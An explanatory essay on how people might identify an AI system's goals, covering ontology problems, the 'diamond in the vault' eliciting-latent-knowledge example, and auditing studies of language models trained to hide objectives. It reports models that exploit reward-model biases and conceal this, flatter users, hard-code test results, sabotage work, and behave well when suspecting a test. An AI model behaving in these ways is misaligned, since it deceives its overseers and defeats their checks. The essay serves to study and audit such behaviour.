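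Adam Brown of Google DeepMind is more hopeful about the third stage. In the same set of interviews, he said he expects AI to become better than people at finding, interpreting and explaining proofs. Language models already patiently explain things he doesn't know, and he thinks they could do the same for new mathematics by breaking a complicated proof into parts.

Some evidence supports this. Rubinstein wrote his guide with Claude and two other AI systems, and Holtz drew on it for her six pages. Instead of reading AI-written papers directly, Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales asks the AI for the new ideas and the overall picture, then tries to fill in the details himself. But in August, Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine gave up on a paper by Claude after two hours because it was too complicated. People also steered most of the successful explanations of the Riemann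 proof.

An AI-written explanation is also less certain than the code it explains, because Lean can verify the 76,000 lines but not a paragraph of English about what they mean. A model could describe a valid step wrongly, and a reader who knew that the proof was correct might trust the description too much.

### Why a goal is harder to certify

The Riemann hypothesis, like the paperclip maximiser's goal, shows that people can understand an end without understanding the means, though the means can matter a great deal. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis. As the newsletter Understanding AI recounts, the AI turns the solar system into "computronium", material for computing, to maximise its computing power for the problem.

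That AI's goal of proving the Riemann hypothesis is clear, and Lean could confirm that it had succeeded. A person who knew the goal would correctly expect the AI to prefer a world with a proof to an otherwise identical world without one. She might also assume that it would rather leave the hypothesis unproved than destroy the Earth, because any human mathematician would, but the goal doesn't imply this.

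Bostrom's example also assumes that everyone knows what the goal is. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes a given statement, and people had agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before there was a proof. If a trained system says it wants people to live long lives free of disease, we can doubt whether that is its actual goal, because nobody wrote a definition of the goal to compare with what it says. A checker could perhaps prove that a plan would lead to such lives, but that wouldn't show that the system wants them, or that it wants nothing else.

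Successfully shortening the proof depended on the same agreed statement. Sernau's team could delete millions of lines, run the checkers again and know that the five theorems still held. Someone who cut a thousand-page description of a system's goal to one page would have no such program to detect that she had left out the system's indifference to whether people are awake. She could give readers a ranking test and compare their answers with the full description or with the system's own choices. But the test would cover only the worlds someone had thought to describe, whereas Alpöge and Claude's proof covers all the zeta function's infinitely many zeros.

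## "Make diamonds": a simple goal whose terms change meaning

Someone could try to state a goal as exactly as mathematicians have stated the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky's standard example is an AI that makes as much diamond as possible, a goal he picked because diamond seems easy to define. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, measures diamond by counting the carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any atom with six protons in its nucleus, however many neutrons it has.

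This definition already departs a little from "make diamonds". It adds up the time that each atom spends with its four bonds, so one diamond that lasts a thousand years scores the same as a hundred of the same size that last ten. It also counts some things that nobody would call diamond, such as neopentane, a gas whose molecules each have five carbon atoms, one of them bonded to the other four. The AI would still make diamond, because nearly every atom in a diamond counts and only a fifth of the carbon in neopentane does. Arbital accepts any exact definition whose highest score goes to something people would recognise as diamond.

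### When "carbon atom" is no longer a basic item

An agent's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes hypothetical programmers who know about atoms but not what is inside them. In their AI's model of the world, every atom is a basic object with a type number and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Carbon is type 6. The programmers tell the AI to count the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects.

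The AI then discovers that atoms have nuclei made of protons and neutrons, and later that these are patterns in quantum fields. Its best model no longer contains any type-6 objects, so there is nothing for the rule to count. A person would say that carbon atoms had turned out to be nuclei with six protons, and would carry on making diamonds. Arbital calls reinterpreting the goal in this way "utility rebinding". It is easy for most objects, but the goal's original wording doesn't settle every case.

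| Object | With atoms as basic items | With nuclear and quantum physics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diamond | Counts | Counts |
| Graphite, where each atom has bonds to three others | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Glass cut like a diamond | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Diamond made of carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon | Counts, since the model can't tell it apart | Open: it forms the same bonds but is heavier and radioactive |
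| An atom in a superposition of bonded and unbonded | The model has no such case | Open: it could count fully, partly or not at all |

Programmers who know about neutrons can settle the fourth case in advance by writing "any number of neutrons", as the definition above does. The early programmers couldn't have written that because they didn't know there was anything to settle. People have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and if something unknown underlies them, today's programmers could be in the same position.

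Only about one carbon atom in a trillion is carbon-14, so a reader who guessed wrong about whether it counts toward the goal would still almost always predict a weak agent's behavior correctly. But neutrons can turn nitrogen into carbon-14, as happens naturally in the upper atmosphere. If carbon-14 counts, an agent powerful enough to do this on a large scale could make diamonds from the nitrogen that makes up most of the air.

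Learning more physics wouldn't tell the agent what to do about carbon-14. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning something people should care about a great deal. Someone could know every relevant fact about chimpanzees' brains and still have to decide whether they count as people in that sense. Asking the programmers might not help either. If the agent's instructions define a programmer as something made of carbon atoms, the agent first has to work out whether there are any programmers.

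An agent that never revises its ontology could behave far more strangely. Suppose it can only consider universes made of basic atoms. The simplest such universe that fits the results of quantum experiments is one where a gigantic computer made of basic atoms simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation. Arbital says it isn't obvious what the agent would do. A person who had been told, accurately, that the agent wanted carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours would expect it to make diamonds.

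A real AI would probably run into trouble well before it discovered new physics. It couldn't model the whole world atom by atom, so it would use different descriptions for different jobs, such as wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. Whenever it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds, it would have to restate its goal in terms of the new representation.

### Carrying a utility function across

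*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) proposes a way to do this automatically for ontologies with a finite number of states.

1. Describe both models by their states, how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and how likely each state is to produce each sensor reading.
2. Look for a map φ that gives every new state a set of probabilities over the old states, and for a second map from old states to new ones.
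3. Choose the two maps that let each model predict as well as possible what the other predicts, for both the effects of actions and the sensor readings.
4. Give each new state the average of the old utilities, weighted by φ.

Suppose the agent's old model contains only carbon, with a utility of 1, and uranium, with a utility of 0. The new model contains carbon-12, carbon-14 and uranium. For simplicity, the agent can only wait, and no material turns into another. The agent's only sensor is a chemical test that gives the result "carbon" for both kinds of carbon.

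De Blanc measures mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If one model is certain of a reading and the other gives it probability p, the penalty is log₂(1/p) bits. Mapping carbon-14 to carbon predicts its reading correctly, so p = 1 and the penalty is zero. Mapping it half to carbon and half to uranium costs 1 bit, and mapping it entirely to uranium makes the penalty infinite. The best map therefore sends both kinds of carbon to carbon:

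- carbon-12: 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1
- carbon-14: 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1
- uranium: 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0

If a Geiger counter replaces the chemical test, it is silent for carbon-12 and clicks for carbon-14 and uranium. In the old model, carbon is silent and uranium clicks, so the best map now sends carbon-14 to uranium, and carbon-14's utility falls to 0. The goal and the discovery are the same as before, so whether the agent would make diamonds out of carbon-14 depends on the sensor.

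De Blanc's own example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best maps his program found match each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. The new middle square is split, with 0.503 going to the old second square and 0.496 to the old third. The right end gets a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, which is what most people would expect.

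The same map would give a less obvious answer if the agent had wanted to stand in the third square from the left. The new third square would be worth 0.496 and the fourth would be worth 1, so someone who had been told "it wants to be in the third square" would look for it in the wrong place.

Other choices also affect the result. De Blanc's score weights the effects of actions and the sensor readings equally, and a different weighting could favour a different map. His program started from random values and found several solutions that no small change would improve, so he reported the best of ten runs. He calls the method ad hoc, says it needs too much computation for large ontologies, and hoped others would find better methods. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) describes his paper as a preliminary attempt, and says much work remains on when a model's answers still hold after a change in its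 variables. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives an exact condition for one kind of translation between ontologies: it must turn one ontology's description of a situation into the other's.

### The diamond in the vault

De Blanc assumed that somebody could read both models, but people who know what a diamond is may still be unable to find diamonds in a trained neural network's model of the world. They might instead ask the AI to report on diamonds in plain language. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why it would be hard to know whether the AI's answers were honest.

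They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. It considers many plans, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out the plan whose predicted video looks best to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or feed the camera a false picture. If the AI can predict what the camera will show after such a plan, it presumably has the information that the diamond will be gone.

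To get this information, the developers add a part to the network, called a reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator looks up the diamond's location in the AI's model and puts the answer into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person who watched the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

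| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens and takes it | Obviously a photograph | No | No |
| A thief feeds the camera a perfect false picture and takes it | The diamond | No | Yes |

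People can check the first three cases, where the two reporters agree. Training therefore gives both the same score, and nobody can tell from the answers which reporter they have. If the people labeling the examples sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it copies those mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues considered many possible remedies and looked for a case where each would fail. For example, developers could favour the simpler reporter, because a translator needs only a dictionary from the AI's concepts to human ones, while a human simulator needs a whole model of how people think. But if the AI's model of the world is large and strange enough, the dictionary will be longer than the model of a person. Favouring the faster reporter can fail too. Suppose a thief first makes the camera show the diamond whatever happens and only then decides whether to steal it.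 The AI can work out what people will believe before it works out whether the diamond was stolen, so the fastest reporter is the one that reports what people will believe.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) later showed that the difficulty is general. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, they proved that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee an honest reporter, even if all the feedback in training is correct. The proof assumes only that the people or programs giving the feedback would get the answer wrong in some situation outside training. It doesn't show that training is likely to produce the dishonest reporter, and it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the network. Christiano and colleagues also thought that something beyond behaviour would be necessary.

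Friedl and colleagues also assumed that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. They point out that without this assumption, it is hard even to define an honest answer. An AI might predict society from principles about how ideas spread that don't refer to individual people. If asked what one voter wants, it would have no belief to report directly and would have to construct an answer.

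Either kind of reporter could produce an AI's account of its own goals. A human simulator would give people the conclusions they would have reached themselves from watching the system. They would find the account convincing, and it would be right in every case they could check.

### Where a strong search ends up

The vault's AI picks the plan whose video looks best, so "it keeps the diamond safe" is a slightly wrong summary of its goal. Suppose the summary is correct for 9,999 of every 10,000 plans. The remaining plan fools the camera, and its video looks slightly better than any honest plan's because it never shows any danger. If the AI picks the best-looking of n randomly chosen plans, it will pick one that fools the camera whenever there is at least one among them, which has probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

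| Plans considered | Chance that the diamond is lost |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.99% |

The summary is equally accurate in every row. It nearly always predicts the weak system's choice but rarely predicts the strong system's, because a system that searches for the highest score will find the rare plans that look safe but aren't. Only about one in 2,000 ranking tests with five randomly chosen plans would include such a plan. These numbers are invented, but any summary that is wrong about the highest-scoring outcomes will fail to predict a strong system's choices in the same way.

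An equally short summary, "It wants the camera to show a diamond", would predict the fraud. But while the system is weak, people have little reason to prefer this summary to the more reassuring one, since both fit everything they have seen.

With extra cameras, fewer plans could fool them all. If only one plan in a billion could, a system that considered 100,000 plans would find one about once in 10,000 searches. Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a more capable system would search more plans. People could also refuse to build systems that choose plans nobody can follow, but Christiano and colleagues worry that somebody would build such systems anyway if they worked much better.

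The system's real goal may also differ from the intended one in more ways than anyone has listed. In *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Nate Soares suggests that training an AI to want diamonds might leave it wanting glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or to be near diamonds. In a jeweller's shop, these goals would all lead to much the same choices. With a planet's worth of material, an agent that wanted glitter might find something easier to produce than diamond. One respondent agreed that the right goal is hard to instil but thought fairly simple changes to training would plausibly solve the problem.

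### Whether different minds find the same concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis is more hopeful. It holds that the world makes some concepts useful, so very different minds will tend to arrive at them. If "diamond" is one of these, a superintelligence could learn any amount of new physics and still have the concept. *core assumptions of elk* says the vault problem similarly assumes that "diamond" is a natural concept for the AI as well as for people, and would be unsolvable otherwise.

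Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when one mind's concept must be translatable into another's. Their main example is temperature. Take two separate portions of gas in a container that has settled to an even temperature. Two conditions hold, at least approximately:

- **Redundancy.** Either portion alone is enough to work out the temperature.
- **Mediation.** For anyone who knows the temperature, studying one portion reveals nothing more about the other.

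Suppose a second mind makes the same predictions about the gas but has different concepts. If its concepts fully explain how the two portions are related, they must contain the temperature, because both portions carry that information and a full explanation of their relation must include all the information they share. Wentworth and Lorell also showed the converse, that a concept is guaranteed to have a translation only if each portion reveals it, since the second mind could use the complete state of one portion as its concept.

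The theorem still holds when its conditions are only nearly true. In one example, someone flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000. The same side usually comes up more often in both batches, so the more common side is nearly redundant. A mind that thinks only in terms of the coin's exact bias can then work out the more common side with at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty on average, compared with 1 bit for a completely open yes-or-no question.

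"Diamond" seems to pass fairly well. Half a crystal is enough to identify the material, and once you know the material, most of the remaining detail in one half is little help in predicting the other. But this doesn't settle whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Each half of such a diamond also shows that it is made of carbon-14, so a second mind would have that concept too. Both minds could understand the question perfectly and still answer it differently.

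Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural concepts of this kind don't always exist, and that people and AIs would still have to work out which words refer to them. As evidence that minds converge in practice, they point out that babies learn words from a few examples. A child who learns "dog" after hearing it twice must already have had something like the right category in mind. They also cite researchers who have found recognisable human concepts inside neural networks, and a 2024 paper by Huh and three colleagues proposing that networks become more alike as they grow. Huh and colleagues called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances.

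*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) has weakened that last piece of evidence. It showed that common measures of similarity give higher scores to larger networks even when the networks have no real similarity. A network represents each picture or sentence as a list of numbers, and longer lists produce more apparent similarity by chance. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks of 24 layers have 576 pairs of layers, and two of 96 layers have 9,216, so the best match between deeper networks is more likely to be high by chance.

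To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that, for example, each picture was matched with the wrong caption. They then measured how far the real score exceeded the scores from shuffled data. Most of the growing similarity in networks' overall arrangement of items disappeared. The networks still tended to have the same items as close neighbours, even when one was trained on pictures and the other on text, but the distances between those neighbours did not match.

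*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) is somewhat more favourable, reporting that networks also come to share relations across the whole collection of items. The convergence is much weaker, though, when the measure requires closer agreement on distances. Agreeing on which items are most alike, without agreeing on how alike they are, may be enough for everyday communication. Two minds could agree that a laboratory-grown stone is very like a diamond and that a brick isn't. But to predict whether a system would accept the stone as a substitute, a person would need to know how much the remaining difference matters to the system.

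The least encouraging result comes from *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models were most alike in the layers that process the input, before they settle on an answer, and on hard problems where their reasoning failed. Untrained models were more alike than trained ones, with similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612, so some of the similarity comes from their shared design. The paper compares the models to mammals, whose brains detect edges in much the same way but plan and make decisions quite differently. Goals affect planning and decisions, where the models had less in common.

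Two networks might not represent the same thing even if their representations are very similar. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis has no adequate test for what a representation is about, so people could mistake a chance correlation for a shared picture of reality. It suggests looking at how networks use their representations in actual tasks. For goals, such a test might check whether two systems that both seem to have the concept "diamond" pick out the same unfamiliar objects as diamonds.

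Convergence probably also depends on the kind of concept. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that advanced AI will keep human-like concepts for things people can see and handle, such as dogs and tables, because there may be no better way to sort them. It predicts unfamiliar concepts in fundamental physics and mathematics, where people have replaced their own concepts several times since the ancient Greeks. Concepts invented for a special purpose, like "pawn" in chess, could also be unfamiliar, since nobody would think of them without that purpose.

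"Diamond" belongs partly to both groups, because people recognise diamonds by sight but define them by their atoms. A superintelligence that had read human books would almost certainly know what people mean by the word. If its goal used a slightly different concept, it could tell them so and list the objects that fit only one of the two concepts. Developers would still need a way to tell whether that list came from a direct translator or a human simulator.

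## Hidden objectives that auditors found and put into words

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether people can discover an AI system's goal and state it in plain words. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave a version of Claude an objective, trained it to keep the objective secret, and asked four teams who didn't know the objective to find it.

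### Training a model to have a secret

The objective was to exploit reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. Reward models copy human judgement imperfectly, so a language model can sometimes raise its score with answers that people wouldn't like.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. They followed the original's three stages but used some different methods.

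1. **Beliefs.** The model trained on documents describing 52 biases of reward models, all of them invented. For example, reward models supposedly prefer recipes that include chocolate, however unsuitable, and mark down health advice that tells people to see a doctor.
2. **Behaviour.** The researchers trained the model to prefer answers that acted on 46 of the biases. They held back five others. The model had read about these five, but the researchers removed any example where one of them could have applied.
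3. **Concealment.** Claude played an interrogator who tried to extract a confession, and the researchers trained the model to prefer answers that gave nothing away.

The third stage worked well. The model had written that photosynthesis was up to 3.5% efficient, "or roughly 1:28 odds", and a user asked about the unusual format. Before the third stage, the model's answer attributed the format to a bias in reward models, but afterwards its answer was that it simply found this way of expressing probabilities helpful.

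### Four teams of auditors

According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three of the four teams had the model's weights (the numbers that make up its network) and samples of the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and failed despite extensive efforts. Marks described human teams spending "a few days" on audits like these.

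Researchers could uncover the objective in several ways. The model had learned to hide it when answering as the assistant, but when researchers had it write the user's next message instead, 1.2% of attempts revealed something about reward-model biases. Having it complete a third-person description of an assistant's behaviour did so in 11.4% of attempts. Researchers also found internal features that became active when the model was considering its objective, even if the question was innocuous. When Anthropic later gave automated auditors the same task, searching the training data and reading the model's internal state were key to success.

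The first two tricks stopped working on the replication after its third stage, so better training in concealment can remove some of this evidence. Only one team lacked access to the weights and data, and its failure may partly have been bad luck. But most people would have the same limits with a superintelligence. They could question it but not inspect its weights or training data.

### What one sentence predicts

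The successful teams found that the model does whatever it believes its raters reward. Two of the replication's test questions show how much this one-sentence description tells a reader. One asks for a classic French onion soup recipe, and in the other, someone who has been vomiting blood for two days asks for home remedies.

A reader who knows only the sentence that states the goal will probably expect an ordinary soup recipe and urgent advice to see a doctor, because she would reward those answers herself. But training pushes the model to put chocolate in the soup and not mention a doctor. She predicts wrongly even though she knows the goal, because she doesn't know what the model believes about its raters.

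The sentence therefore explains what the list of 52 biases is for, but it can't replace the list. Adding chocolate to recipes is only an instrumental goal, so the model would have no reason to do it after learning that reward models no longer scored it highly. Someone who had seen the recipes and mistook chocolate for a terminal goal would expect the model to keep adding it.

| Situation | Reader knows only the sentence | Reader knows only the 46 trained quirks | Reader knows the sentence and all the biases |
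|---|---|---|---|
| Onion soup recipe | No chocolate | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| Vomiting blood | "See a doctor" | No mention of a doctor | No mention of a doctor |
| One of the five held-back biases applies | Has to guess | Ordinary answer | Answer that exploits the bias |
| A news article says reward models like bullet points | More bullet points | No change | More bullet points |

The held-back biases are the best evidence for the sentence. In the replication, the second stage made the model exploit them more often, though it had never practised doing so. When Sheshadri and colleagues instead trained the model only to imitate high-scoring answers, it picked up the trained quirks but exploited the held-back biases less often than before. An auditor who had seen only the trained quirks might have written the same sentence about both versions, and it would have been wrong about the one trained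 by imitation.

The prediction about bullet points was less accurate. The researchers showed models a set of news articles, one of which revealed a new preference held either by reward models or by somebody else, such as a mathematician. In the Claude Haiku version, training widened the difference between the two cases by 11 percentage points. In the Llama version, the difference was small and could have been due to chance. Someone who relied on the sentence would have expected a much larger effect.

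The Llama version's internals also provided some evidence that the quirks were connected. One internal feature was active when the model put a country's population in brackets, added needless decimal places, recommended a film or encouraged people to vote, and it was also active on the training documents about biases. But in the original Llama, the same feature responded to chemistry terms and machine learning, so nobody could have identified the objective just by looking at the feature.

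### Automated auditors

Human auditors can play the same game only once, because afterward they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported giving the original game to an AI agent with similar tools. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its first idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

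Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test in *AuditBench*. They made 56 Llama models, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours, two methods of planting the behaviour and two methods of training the model to conceal it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and wrote ten guesses. The agent succeeded if any of the ten described the behaviour.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by giving the model many different pieces of raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format, so that the model wasn't answering as the assistant. How the models had been trained mattered at least as much as which tool the agent used. The agent's average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it,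 and 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training in concealment.

The kind of behaviour made a large difference too.

| Hidden behaviour | Found by conversation alone | Found with a helpful tool |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information that could lead to harm to animals | 60 of 64 attempts | Not needed |
| Agrees with users even when they are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64, with summaries of longer test conversations |
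| Criticises AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws | 1 of 16, in the easiest group | 15 of 16, with many prepared openings for the model's answers |
| Gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers | Rarely | 15 of 16, in the easiest group, by having the model write the user's messages |

Agents easily found behaviours that appear in many ordinary conversations, such as flattery. They often missed behaviours with a narrow trigger, such as the mention of a particular law or a claim to work at Anthropic, because they had no reason to say those things. This is a serious weakness if a system might behave well only until it has power, since few conversations will contain that trigger.

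Sometimes the agents had the evidence but described it wrongly. One model became much more cheerful as a conversation went on. The agents read summaries of its rising enthusiasm, called it sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and missed the behaviour. A reader who believed that diagnosis would expect the model to agree with her mistakes, not to be more excited in its tenth message than in its first. Another model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The agents saw internal features connected with the format of programming problems but only asked general questions about coding. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* says Anthropic's earlier agents also struggled to detect this kind of cheating, as well as subtle self-promotion.

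Newer tools have improved the scores somewhat. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trains models to report what they have learned, reached 59% on AuditBench, against 53% for the next best method in its own tests. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of 83% to 91% from pushing a model's internal state towards honesty. But it tested only models that had learned from documents, on which the best of AuditBench's original tools had already reached 83% to 87%.

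Some failures may come from flaws in the benchmark, because an auditor can't fairly be expected to find a behaviour that hardly ever appears. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them in an experiment. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half its answers to suitable prompts, and far more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven of the 13 passed.

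These scores also measure whether an auditor can name a behaviour, not whether the auditor can predict it. An agent that wrote "it dislikes regulation" might get credit without knowing that the model objects only to rules about AI. In a ranking test, the auditor would instead predict which of two answers the model would give to each new question.

### Audits of released models

Companies now run audits of this kind before they release a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's procedure on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher then had two hours to read the reports and decide which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

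Working alone, the agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually detected the sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

None of the three saboteurs had been trained to hide its sabotage from auditors. But when someone pressed one of them to release an AI model without authorisation, it considered in its written reasoning that this might be a test, and that refusing might give it more freedom for real sabotage later. It then refused. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

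In 2025, Anthropic used automated agents to audit Claude Opus 4 before its public release. They found what Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" state, a tendency for long conversations between copies of the model to drift into spiritual themes. Nobody had planted this, and auditors could describe it clearly, but the description doesn't identify anything the model was trying to achieve. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models. Anthropic found none of them egregiously misaligned, though all except OpenAI's o3 showed some sycophancy. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in test scenarios. These are plain descriptions of what models did, but several goals could explain each behavior.

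A released model comes with no answer to check against, so it is hard to know what a clean audit means. Suppose that one model in ten had a hidden objective, and that an audit never raised a false alarm. If it found 58% of hidden objectives, the chance that a model with a clean audit still had one would be

(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) = 4.5%

If an auditor found only 22% of hidden objectives, as in AuditBench's hardest group, the chance that a model had one would fall only from 10% to 8% after an audit that found nothing. The 10% is an invented figure, and an auditor's success rate on planted objectives may be a poor guide to its success on real ones.

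### Objectives that began as sentences

The researchers first described every objective in these games in English, then generated training data from the description and asked auditors to recover the objective. A goal that depended on a machine concept couldn't have been in the test, so the results can't show how often people would fail to put such a goal into words. The chess experiment had a similar limit, because it left out concepts that another network couldn't learn.

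Planting an objective also leaves clues. The original model's training data included documents that described the biases one by one, so reading them would come close to revealing the objective. A goal that emerged by accident over long training would come with no such documents. Sheshadri and colleagues add that their kind of narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a network, whereas a naturally acquired goal might be spread more widely.

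The planted goal was also simple in form. In the replication, an answer's reward was the number of applicable biases it acted on. Each bias counted separately, so the goal was easy to explain with a list. If the goal had included chocolate only in answers that didn't mention a doctor, with a similar condition on each of the other 51 biases, readers would have learned much less from the auditors' sentence.

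Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, looked for biases that nobody had planted. They had a language model suggest possible biases in real reward models and refine its suggestions. Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model that anyone can download, often favoured answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. So ordinary training does produce quirks that can be described in a few words, and the invented biases about chocolate aren't as far-fetched as they sound. However, this method can only find biases that can be expressed in English, because it starts from suggestions written in English.

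The other main objection is that the auditors were at least as capable as the models. Llama 3.3 70B is weaker than the experts who studied the original game, and the model in that game was not superintelligent either. That model hid its objective only in the ways its training had covered, and revealed it when writing the user's messages. A more capable system could work out for itself which kinds of question would expose it. Marks told VentureBeat that his team could probably catch every such case at the time, but might not always be able to.

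Auditors will become more capable too, and AI systems may help them. These games show that people can sometimes discover a goal that a system denies having, provided they can look inside it and search its training data. That is more than the human simulator in the vault example would suggest, because the successful auditors didn't have to rely on what the model told them.

### Whether current models have one goal

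The auditors in the original game knew there was an objective to find, but an auditor of an ordinary model may be looking for something that doesn't exist. The strongest evidence that models have something like a single scale of values is still the consistency that Mazeika and colleagues measured. They treated the remaining inconsistent answers as random noise, assuming that each outcome has an average utility and that the model's estimate of it varies slightly each time.

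In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether noise could explain the inconsistencies in models' choices. Suppose a model picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. If it has one ranking and ordinary random noise, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The seven models they tested on four sets of 50 items broke this rule too often for any single noisy ranking to explain.

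In one set of questions, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B had to choose which of two people a runaway car should hit. It chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly preferred hitting the old woman to hitting the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several rankings, each consistent, and uses a different one on different occasions. Three rankings are enough to produce a circle. Suppose a model uses each of these a third of the time:

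- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

The model will then choose A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and C over A two times in three. A utility function fitted to all its answers would rate the three outcomes equally, but the model is never indifferent between them, so it would always be wrong to say that the model has no preference.

A mixture of rankings often predicted new answers better than a single one. Explaining DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about the runaway car took the equivalent of nearly five rankings, while explaining those of Google's Gemma 4 31B took one. Some of this apparent disagreement is probably confusion rather than different values, because it also took nearly five rankings to explain how a small model, OLMo 3 7B, compared the populations of American cities, where there is a single right answer.

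A model's preferences also depend on what it is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The broad order of 50 outcomes stayed the same across these settings, but the rates at which models would trade one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. For example, a model that treats one outcome as worth ten of another while writing a news article might treat it as worth four, or 25, while writing a Reddit post.

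A person who had learned the model's preferences in one setting would therefore be good at predicting how it ranks very different outcomes, even in another setting, but bad at predicting how much of one good thing it would give up for another. Models are also only partly consistent about moral principles. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), 36 of 60 sets of answers from five models were consistent enough to give a ranking. One principle came first or second in 28 of those rankings, while another was at the top of some and the bottom of others.

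A model's stable ranking of outcomes may not be a goal. In Zhou and Ackerman's writing contests, models wrote no better for outcomes they ranked highly, but they wrote worse when success would fund something generally considered harmful. That work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work written for no stated cause. The cause can therefore affect how well a model writes, but the model's own ranking of outcomes did not help predict when it would.

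Larger models don't necessarily come closer to having one goal. In Mazeika's tests, larger models were more consistent, but among Trhlik's five models, the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was the most sensitive to its task, and the smallest was the least sensitive. Both findings could be right if stronger models are more consistent within a task and also better at adapting to a new one. An accurate explanation of a model's preferences would then have to cover each kind of task, because a single sentence would describe only the preferences in the setting where they were measured.

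The model in the auditing game shows that training can give a model many habits that serve one aim, at least roughly. Developers who rewarded a system for a single result across many tasks might unintentionally produce something similar, and one sentence could then describe the system's aim fairly accurately. Auditors would have to test that sentence on tasks they hadn't used to come up with it, as the replication did with the five held-back biases.

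## Whether a model's account of itself helps people predict it

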